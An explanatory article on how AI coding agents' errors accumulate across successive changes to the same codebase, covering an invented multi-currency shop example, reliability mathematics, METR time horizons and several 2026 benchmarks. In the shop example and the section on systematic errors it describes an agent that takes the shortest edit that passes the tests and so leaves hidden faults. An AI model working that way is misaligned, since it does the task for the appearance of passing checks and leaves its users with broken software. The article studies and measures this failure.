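# How errors compound when AI agents make many successive changes to the same system

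## What does it mean for an AI agent's work to hold together over many changes?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, uses a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it declares the task done. Much of an agent's work is changing something that already exists, most often a codebase (the files that make up a program). Each new request starts from whatever the previous one left. Later changes therefore build on any mistake that nobody noticed, so an agent can do well on single tasks and still leave a program in poor shape after fifty of them.

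An agent's work product is what persists after the agent stops. In most of the research it is a codebase, though it could also be a contract or a dataset. A change is one completed request that alters the work product. A harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, manages how much text it has in front of it, and runs its commands. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, into five systems and gave each the same 100 opening tasks. In one set of runs, the share solved went from 26% in Agentless to 52% in Claude Code. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a fix and checking it, while Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, lets the model explore and revise. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

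Programmers check software with tests, which are small programs that run one part of the product and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test might put two 20-dollar mugs in a shopping basket and check that the total is 40 dollars. Agents can usually run a project's tests themselves, although evaluators hold some back for scoring. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks behaviour that worked before. Tests catch regressions only in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

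"Long-horizon", the usual label for ambitious agent work, covers several kinds of work. One is a single long task, such as spending a day translating a program into another programming language, with the result judged at the end. Another is repetition, such as answering a thousand customer emails, where a bad reply to one customer doesn't affect the next. A third is a series of changes to the same work product, where each request arrives after the agent has finished the previous one. Errors can compound from one request to the next only in this third kind. Early steps also shape later ones within a single long task, but there the agent knows the whole goal and can revise its earlier steps before anyone relies on the result. In a series of changes, the agent doesn't know what the next request will be, and it may well start that request in a fresh session, with no record of why the earlier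 code was written as it was.

### An invented example: the shop that began selling in euros

In an invented example, a shop sells mugs online, and its program stores every price as a plain number. The number 20 means twenty dollars, since the shop has only ever sold in dollars. Over a year, the owner asks an agent for four changes: a second currency, refunds, sales tax and a monthly report.

For the second currency, the owner wants customers in France to pay in euros. The thorough solution stores a currency next to every amount, which requires editing the basket, the checkout, the invoices and the order history. A much shorter solution keeps amounts as plain numbers and adds a rule at the checkout that converts the price and prints a euro sign if the customer's address is in France. The order record then holds 18 for a French order and 20 for an American one, with no currency stored for either.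 The new tests check that a customer in Lyon and a customer in Chicago both get the right price, and they pass, as do all the older tests. Someone comparing the two solutions at this point could reasonably prefer the shorter one.

Next, the agent adds refunds. The refund code has to pay people back in the right currency, but the order record does not contain one, so the agent copies the address rule from the checkout. It then adds tax, using a third copy of the rule. The tests pass after each change.

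Then the owner asks for the report, with all sales totalled in dollars. The program now needs the currency of each past order, and the address rule gives the wrong answer for anybody who has moved. A woman who paid 18 euros in Lyon and now lives in Chicago shows up as an 18-dollar sale. The report's test fails because it includes a customer like her. The refund code has had the same fault since the agent wrote it, but no test covered a customer who had moved. The agent now adds a currency to each order record, as the thorough solution would have done at the start. It updates the checkout, the tax code and the report but overlooks the refund code, which still expects a bare number and crashes, so a refund test that had passed for months fails.

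The old orders are also a problem. If a customer has moved, the shop has no record of which currency she paid in, and no edit to the code can recover it. Recording the currency of existing orders would have been trivial at the first change, because they were all in dollars. Still, if the owner had never wanted more than a price in euros, the shortcut would have saved a day's work without causing any problems.

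Beck (2002) describes a similar request in *Test Driven Development*. WyCash, a real program for managing bond portfolios, handled only dollar bonds, and a prospective customer asked for other currencies. Its developer, Ward Cunningham, created a "money" object that could handle several currencies. The book's first chapter, *Multi-Currency Money*, gives a sample report with one holding worth 25,000 dollars and another worth 60,000 Swiss francs. At 1.5 francs to the dollar, the total is 65,000 dollars, but a program that stored and added plain numbers would print 85,000.

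### Three ways for a series to go wrong

The shop had two kinds of problems. First, its code became harder to extend. After the tax change, the address rule was in three places, and although no test failed, any later work on currencies meant finding all three. Then its behaviour broke, when the refund test that used to pass began to fail.

A series of changes can also go wrong when the agent loses track of an earlier requirement. Suppose the owner said, when asking the agent to add refunds, that no staff page should show a customer's home address. Months later, the agent writes the report in a fresh session and prints the address beside each sale. The report is new, so no existing feature has broken, but it violates the owner's instruction. Only a test written to cover future pages would catch the mistake.

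These are worth separating because they need different repairs. Pan and colleagues make a related distinction between code debt and inherited test failures, both of which an agent can inherit from its own past work. Code debt is code that passes its tests but is harder to build on, perhaps because it spreads over more files than it needs to. An inherited test failure is a test of an earlier requirement that already fails when the next change begins. Better-designed code would help with the debt, while the remedy for inherited failures is to stop them from carrying forward. In the shop, a fifth change would start with the refund test already failing, and nobody would have asked the agent to fix it.

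### Human programmers have the same problem

Software engineers described all this decades before there were AI agents. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) introduced the metaphor behind technical debt, the extra work that past shortcuts add to future changes: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." He thought a little debt was useful because it speeds up development, provided that programmers promptly rewrite the code. Until they do, the time they spend working around not-quite-right code is the interest, which he warned could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill. Later works such as *Managing Technical Debt* apply the term well beyond first-time code. In *Software Aging*, Parnas (1994) argued that a program ages when its owners don't update it as users' needs change, and also when people change it without understanding the original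 design. Each such change adds an exception that the next maintainer has to know on top of the original rules, until nobody understands the product. Maintainers also tend not to update the documentation, so it becomes less accurate and makes the next change harder still. An agent that opens an unfamiliar codebase in a fresh session is in much the same position as Parnas's maintainers, and this may be true for every change it makes.

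Meir Lehman tried to turn such observations into a theory, starting from data he collected at IBM in 1968 and from the growth of its operating system OS/360. His *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* lists eight laws for programs that do a job in the real world. The first is that such a program becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. The second is that its complexity grows as they adapt it, unless somebody works to limit that complexity. Lehman expects growth to slow either way, because the team either spends time on that work instead of new features or gets bogged down in complexity. The evidence for the laws is uneven. Godfrey and German note in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws* that Lehman and his co-authors came to mean "law" in the looser sense of the social sciences. In *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues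 (2013) tabulated nine main studies of open-source software. All nine supported the first law, but eight counted against the second, at least in part. Several of the eight measured only size, on the reasoning that a project bogged down in complexity should not keep growing faster, but a study of the Linux kernel that also measured complexity found evidence against the law too. The second law makes an exception for programs whose complexity somebody works to limit, so it can accommodate these results but is hard to refute. The safer reading is that decay is a constant risk that steady maintenance can hold off, and whether agents do that maintenance has to be measured.

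### Why SWE-bench cannot see it

For several years the best-known measure of coding agents was SWE-bench, which can't show whether an agent's work holds together over many changes because it tests each change separately. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (sets of edits that a contributor proposes to a project) in 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then kept only those where the fix made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each, the model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood just before the human fix, and edits the code. The task counts as solved if the tests for the issue pass along with the task's other tests, a median of 51, which check that earlier behaviour still works. The codebases average 438,000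 lines, and the human fixes average about 33 lines.

The best model of 2023 solved about 2% of these tasks. Scores then rose so far that the benchmark lost much of its use. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes SWE-bench Verified, the version people came to rely on, as 500 tasks that reviewers validated by hand. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites an OpenAI statement that even this version no longer measures frontier coding ability. But harder or newer tasks of the same kind would not help with stacked changes, because the problem is where each task starts and what happens to the result.

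SWE-bench's 51 extra tests can detect a regression that appears immediately, but they can't detect when an edit makes the next change harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing an agent that hard-codes a brittle fix with one that writes clean code that others can extend. Both may pass the same tests, and the difference appears only when new requirements arrive. SWE-bench never adds requirements to the agent's code, because the evaluator scores each edit and discards it, then starts the next task from code that human developers wrote.

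Developers start with a codebase S₀. Their first change produces S₁, their second produces S₂, and so on. A SWE-bench-style evaluation tests the agent's second change on S₁ and its third on S₂. In continuous use, the agent builds on its own earlier changes instead. If A₁ and A₂ are its first two changes, its second starts from A₁(S₀) and its third from A₂(A₁(S₀)).

Suppose the shop's four requests were four SWE-bench tasks. By the time the agent got to the report, human developers would have stored a currency with every order, so the agent would only have to convert the amounts and add them. It might well pass all four tasks, for an isolated score of 100%. The isolated score is the share of changes that pass when each starts from a correct earlier state. The owner cares about the cumulative score, which is the share of changes after which the new tests and all earlier tests pass, except tests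 for requirements the owner has deliberately dropped. The shop's cumulative score is 75%, and every further change counts as a failure until somebody repairs the refunds.

Pan and colleagues describe a case from the open-source project python_unidiff. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made a first change that split its input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. They then gave the same agent the next task twice. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version of the first change, but when it started from its own version, it reused the faulty logic and failed. A SWE-bench-style evaluation, which starts each task from the developers' code, would have recorded the first failure and then a success. Pan and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could explain the different results. Estimating the effect reliably would take many such pairs, from evaluations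 that carry the agent's changes forward.

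## How do small error rates add up over a long series of changes?

Suppose an agent gets each change right with probability p, regardless of how the earlier changes went. It gets two in a row right with probability p × p, and n in a row with probability pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of its changes will therefore complete 100 in a row without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it succeeds at 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time.

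Here p is the agent's isolated score, and pⁿ is the chance that the codebase is still sound after n changes if nobody repairs anything. The cumulative score averages that chance over the whole series, including the early changes, when few errors have accumulated. With an isolated score of 99%, the cumulative score is 95% over ten changes and 63% over a hundred. The same agent could therefore get very different cumulative scores on two benchmarks just because one has a longer series.

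The number of changes n that an agent can make with an acceptable chance of success, s, is the solution to pⁿ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per change | Changes until the chance of a clean record falls to 80% | Changes until it falls to 50% | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 4 | 14 | 0.6% |
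| 99% | 22 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 90% |

Raising p, the success rate per change, from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent make about ten times as many changes before its chance of having no failures falls to 50%. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the failure rate, so this 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate, and halving the failure rate doubles it.

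*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If a model has a 50% chance of completing one step, and its successors have the same chance of completing 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, their accuracies on a single step are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The number of steps doubles with each model, but single-step accuracy rises by less each time.

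The formula assumes that errors are never repaired and that one error doesn't change the chance of the next. Both assumptions are doubtful for a codebase. The formula is too pessimistic if errors get repaired, and too optimistic if they cause more errors.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The most widely used data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of software tasks and record how long they take. They then run an agent on the same tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against those times, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This "50% horizon" describes how hard a task the agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unsupervised. The agent is usually several times faster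 than the person.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves, that each agent has a constant hazard. The hazard is the agent's chance of failing in the next minute of a task if it hasn't failed so far, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so an agent would also have a half-life, h, equal to its 50% horizon. Its chance of completing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), which is pⁿ with minutes in place of changes. Doubling the task's length would square the chance of success.

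This implies that the horizon at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the horizon at 50%. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, any one of which can make the attempt fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which should have meant 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

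The case for a constant hazard has since weakened. The METR paper that introduced these horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, but a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would have reduced 46% to 21%.

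Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises as the task goes on if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a κ of 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this means that an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. The result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the assumption of a constant hazard.

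But a falling curve does not show that the hazard falls within any task, because the long tasks and the short tasks are different tasks. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, and the agent gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.3 on the other half. It completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. For four-hour tasks, the figures are 66% and 1%, or 33% overall. If all tasks had the same hazard, a 45% success rate at two hours would imply 20% at four. The overall rate falls more slowly than that because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks and its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones, even though it becomes no more reliable as it works. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about OpenAI's agents, but they are close to OpenAI's figures and show that a constant hazard within each task could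 produce similar results.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it applies to the curves that METR and Hamilton fitted: however precisely anyone measures such a curve, it can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Because METR runs each task several times, Zhao can also compare how often an agent succeeds twice in a row at one task length with how often it succeeds once at double that length. In the invented example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 66% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 33% overall, which matches its success rate in a single run at four hours. The two rates must match if the hazard is constant, because requiring a second success and doubling the length both square the chance of success on each task. Doubling the length would lower the success rate less than requiring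 a second success if the hazard fell during a task, and more if it rose.

None of the models in METR's data showed a clearly falling hazard on this test. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the test indicated a rising hazard. The newer release is less clear, because the rise appeared in only three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest version of the test, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that carries on for longer, but the results would look the same if longer tasks were also harder per hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give some reason to doubt this assumption. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs,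 so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Settling the matter would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

A long series of changes requires very high reliability on each change. An agent needs to get each change right 98.6% of the time to have an even chance of getting 50 right in a row, so the useful number would be something like a 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish one, since measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. If an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. Other curves give very different estimates. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's own curve gives, and the two fit the data about equally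 well.

Even the 50% horizons have become hard to measure because the tasks are becoming too easy for agents. METR has warned since May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". Modelling choices also matter more than they used to. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate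 at which horizons double changes much less, by under 10% in every variation of that analysis.

### What repair changes

Agents do fix some of their own mistakes, and a model that leaves this out will be too gloomy. The simplest way to include it is to treat a system as either clean or broken. Let a be the chance that a change breaks a clean system, and b the chance that a change repairs a broken one. If xₙ is the share of systems that are clean after n changes, then

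xₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)xₙ + b(1 − xₙ).

The share stops moving once breakages and repairs balance, when ax = b(1 − x), which gives x = b/(a + b). Starting from a clean system, the share after n changes is

xₙ = b/(a + b) + [a/(a + b)] × (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

If each change has a 5% chance of breaking a working system and nothing is repaired, only 8% of systems still work after 50 changes. If each change also has a 20% chance of repairing a broken system, the share of working systems levels off instead of continuing to fall. It is 81% after 10 changes and stays at about 80% from 50 changes onward.

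The systems that make up the working 80% change over time. With or without repair, 92% of all systems break at least once in the first 50 changes, and a broken system stays broken for five changes on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on what broke. The long-run share of working systems depends only on the ratio of a to b, so doubling the repair rate has the same effect as halving the breakage rate. In this case, either one raises the share from 80% to 89%.

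But some errors can't be undone. In the invented shop, no edit to the code could recover the currencies of old orders. If one breakage in ten is permanent and the other numbers stay the same, the share of clean systems is 66% after 50 changes and 36% after 200. The share falls far more slowly than without repair, but it keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off.

The repair model is a good way to test a well-known argument that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun assumed that every token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

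The arithmetic is correct for the case where b = 0. As Sinha and colleagues point out about their own version of the formula, it assumes a constant, independent error rate and no self-correction. If the model can notice a wrong turn and go back, the chance of being on track can settle at b/(a + b), however long the answer is. With an error rate of one token in a thousand and no correction, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. An agent that completes one of METR's longer tasks can easily write that much, so either its error rate is far lower or it recovers from many of its errors, and probably both. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some direct evidence of recovery. In transcripts of failed runs, newer models were markedly better at adapting to a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat the action that had failed.

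LeCun's argument still holds for errors that nothing corrects. An agent can only repair what it notices, and once it has declared a change done, it may never look at that code again unless a test fails or somebody complains. For a fault that no test covers, b could be close to zero. The refund fault in the shop was of this kind and would have remained through any number of changes. The chance of having avoided all such faults falls as pⁿ.

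### When one error makes the next more likely

So far, we have assumed that new errors are no more likely in a broken system than in a clean one. Robotics researchers had to drop that assumption long before there were coding agents, because of a problem with imitation learning, or training a program to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that ordinary machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. An imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. For example, if a program that learned to steer by watching a good driver makes one bad turn, it sees the road from the verge, which it never did in training.

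In the worst case, the imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations familiar from the expert, and at every step after its first mistake. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step 1 leads to up to T errors, one at step 2 leads to up to T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. If the imitator could recover at once, it would be εT. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 5 errors instead of 0.1. With 200 steps, it is up to 20 instead of 0.2. Doubling the length therefore quadruples this worst-case total. The quadratic growth is an upper limit, and an imitator that can return to familiar situations will do much better. Ross and Bagnell proposed to help it do so by training it over several rounds of interaction, in which it also meets the situations that its own actions lead to.

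Language models also begin as imitators, since most of their training consists of predicting text, much of it by people. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model would therefore continue a record full of errors with more errors. To test this, they gave each model a dictionary that matches common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out simple steps. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself count against later turns.

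The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right nearly every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B, the best of them, dropped below an even chance within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though nearly all of them could do a single step. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

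That could have happened simply because the conversation was getting long. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length does matter. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when those answers contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve this problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped.

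Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so the effect may well be smaller than it was, but the experiment covered only Qwen3. Sinha and colleagues tested the frontier models of 2025 differently, measuring how many words they could add up in a single reply while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result means roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps, but the test didn't measure how GPT-5 reacts to a record of its own mistakes. The hint of rising hazards in Zhao's analysis, which includes GPT-5, is a reason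 not to assume the problem has gone away.

The cure may also not carry over to codebases. Sinha and colleagues found that the thinking models' reasoning never referred back to earlier answers, which could be why wrong answers did no harm. An agent extending a program can't ignore the earlier code, because it has to change that code. Starting a fresh session removes the old conversation but leaves the old mistakes in the files. In the python_unidiff case that Pan and colleagues describe, the agent reused faulty logic from its own earlier version. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic settings, including the simulated shopping site WebShop, though none of these settings involved maintaining a codebase.

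A small extension of the repair model shows what happens when faults can breed. Count the faults in a system instead of calling it clean or broken. Each change adds a new faults on average, and each existing fault has a chance b of being repaired. Each existing fault also leads to c further faults per change, for example because the agent copies it or builds on it. The expected number of faults, F, then follows

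Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ + a + cFₙ − bFₙ.

If b is greater than c, the average number of faults settles at a/(b − c). Otherwise, it grows without limit. With the earlier values of 0.05 for a and 0.20 for b, the average settles at 0.25 faults when c is 0, 0.5 when c is 0.10, and 1 when c is 0.15. When c is 0.25, the number eventually grows by 5% with every change and doubles about every 14 changes. The agent adds faults to clean code at the same rate, a, in all four cases. An evaluation that always starts from clean code could measure a, but it would miss b and c, which determine whether the number of faults settles or keeps growing.

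### Random and systematic errors

Two agents with the same error rate can fail in quite different ways. One might make a different slip each time it attempts a task, while the other makes the same mistake on every attempt. An Anthropic study, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), separates these with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing a different option each time. The study defines a model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means all its errors are systematic and 1 means they are all random. The motive was AI safety, because an advanced AI that failed through bias would consistently pursue the wrong objective, while failures through variance would look more like industrial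 accidents.

Its main result is that failures become more incoherent the longer models reason or act, even after controlling for task difficulty. In an artificial test environment, variance also became the main source of error as models grew larger, because their bias fell faster than their variance.

If errors simply added up, bias would make up a larger share of the error as a series got longer. Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts, and each entry is off by a random amount of about a dollar, plus a steady ten cents too much. Random errors partly cancel out, so their variance over n independent entries grows in proportion to n. The steady error never cancels, so its square grows in proportion to n². Bias makes up 1% of the expected squared error on a single entry, half by 100 entries, and 90% by 900. A bias too small to notice in a test of single entries can therefore dominate the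 error in the final total. The study instead found that incoherence rose with length, which suggests that errors in a long run of reasoning do not just add. Perhaps a random slip early on sends the whole attempt in another direction, and later steps amplify it. Faults in code don't add up like sums of money either, since one bug rarely cancels another.

The distinction is most useful for deciding whether trying again will help. Repetition can remove random errors, for instance by voting between several attempts, but not systematic ones. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents make many errors of both kinds. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding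 that, across all of METR's data, the runs in 83% of sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Running the agent again from the same starting point usually shows whether an error came from a momentary lapse or a general tendency, which a high failure rate alone does not show. In the shop, if the agent had stored prices as plain numbers because of a lapse, a second attempt would probably have recorded the currency. If it tends to make the shortest edit that passes the tests, ten attempts would all produce a version of the same faulty address rule, and a vote among them would select it. All ten would fail a test with a customer who had moved from Lyon to Chicago.

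## How often do agents break working software as they keep changing it?

The best agents can fix nearly all the isolated bugs in a standard benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that the evaluation company has since archived, put Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on 1 September 2026. But each of those fixes started from code that human developers had written. In five other benchmarks from 2026, agents build on their own earlier changes, and most of the scores are much lower. How much of the difference comes from agents breaking working software is less clear, because a score can also fall when an agent fails to add something new, or because of how the evaluators calculate it.

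*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, draws on the histories of seven open-source projects. It groups their commits (saved sets of edits) into 98 milestones, each of which delivers one coherent piece of functionality. An agent works through a project's 9 to 23 milestones on a single copy of the code, and it moves on to the next milestone even if the previous one failed its tests.

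SWE-STEPS (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Isolated Tasks*) has a similar design with smaller steps. It arranges 963 pull requests from six Python projects into chains of 3 to 11, for 168 chains in total. If the tests fail, the agent sees the error messages and can try again, up to three tries per pull request.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote their own requests for *EvoCode-Bench*. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in all, and later rounds often override requirements from earlier ones. In one 15-round task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing data files. Round 5 replaces the tool's checksums with a different kind, round 10 changes how the tool records them, and round 15 changes the checksums on its snapshots, while everything else has to keep working. The tests in each round cover every requirement still in force, and the attempt ends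 if the agent fails any test.

Each task in SWE-CI, by Chen and colleagues, pairs two versions of a real project that are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents have up to 20 rounds to make the older version pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code. The paper has 100 tasks, while *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later public release with 226. Because the goal stays the same across rounds, SWE-CI is closer to one long task with regular progress checks than to a series of new requests.

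*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent ten successive requests for each of 32 web applications, written in the voice of an ordinary user. One request is to let users pin favourite links to the top of a list and have them return to their old places when unpinned. After the coding agent responds to each request, a second AI agent operates the application in a browser. For every request after the first, it runs five tests: three of the new feature, one of how that feature works with an earlier one, and one repeat of an earlier test. The coding agent never sees the results.

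Deng and colleagues note that SWE-EVO bundles all the changes between two releases into one task and resets the codebase before the next task, so agents never build on their own earlier releases.

| Benchmark | Published | Each change starts from | After a failed change | Isolated scores for comparison | Leading models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | March 2026, since revised | The agent's own code | The agent continues towards the same goal | No | Claude Opus series, GLM-5 |
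| SWE-STEPS | April 2026 | The agent's own code | The agent gets the next request | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 |
| EvoCode-Bench | May 2026 | The agent's own code, which has passed every test so far | The attempt ends | Yes | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| SWE-Milestone | 2026 | The agent's own code | The agent gets the next request | Yes | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3-Codex |
| EvoWeb | October 2026 | The agent's own code | The agent gets the next request | No | Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3, GPT 5.6 Sol |

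### The fall from isolated to continuous work

Deng and colleagues grade each milestone on two things. Recall is the share of the milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares progress with damage:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1),

where "fixed" is the number of new tests that now pass and "broken" is the number of old tests that now fail. The milestone's Score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

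Frontier models scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code. When models built on their own code, the best of 15 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenHands, scored 38%. The same model scored 36% in Claude Code. Scores fell most on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93% to 21%.

A Score of 38% can result from breaking only a small share of the old tests. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 18 of the old ones, or 0.3%, its precision is 50% and its Score is 67%. If it breaks 90 old tests, still under 1.5%, its Score is 29%. The list of old tests also appears to be fixed in advance for each milestone, so a test that the agent broke three milestones ago and never repaired would lower its Score again. The isolated runs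 used the same formula, so the fall is real, but a small share of the old tests could account for most of it.

Deng and colleagues also report a true cumulative score, which was highest for Gemini 3 Pro at 13%, though its Score was only 24%. Opus 4.6 reached 8% in OpenHands and 12% in Claude Code. Most of the milestones that agents passed came early in a project and depended on few others. The 13% isn't comparable to the 80% for isolated work, because the 80% gives credit for partial success.

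In SWE-STEPS, a pull request counts as solved if all its new tests pass and no old test breaks. Shastry and colleagues ran five models on 15 of the chains, which contain 80 pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66% of them when each started from the developers' code and 44% when it built on its own earlier changes. Adding up the results for all five models gives 54% (217 of 400) when starting from the developers' code and 40% (160 of 400) when building on their own changes.

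The loss varied widely between projects. Sqlglot, a library that translates database queries between dialects, accounted for 34 of the 57 lost successes, with the models' total falling from 50 out of 100 to 16. On Conan, a package manager, they did about as well either way, with 39 and 38 out of 50. This may be partly because only about half of the full set of chains contain pull requests that depend on each other. An error in one pull request has little chance to spread if no later one uses that code.

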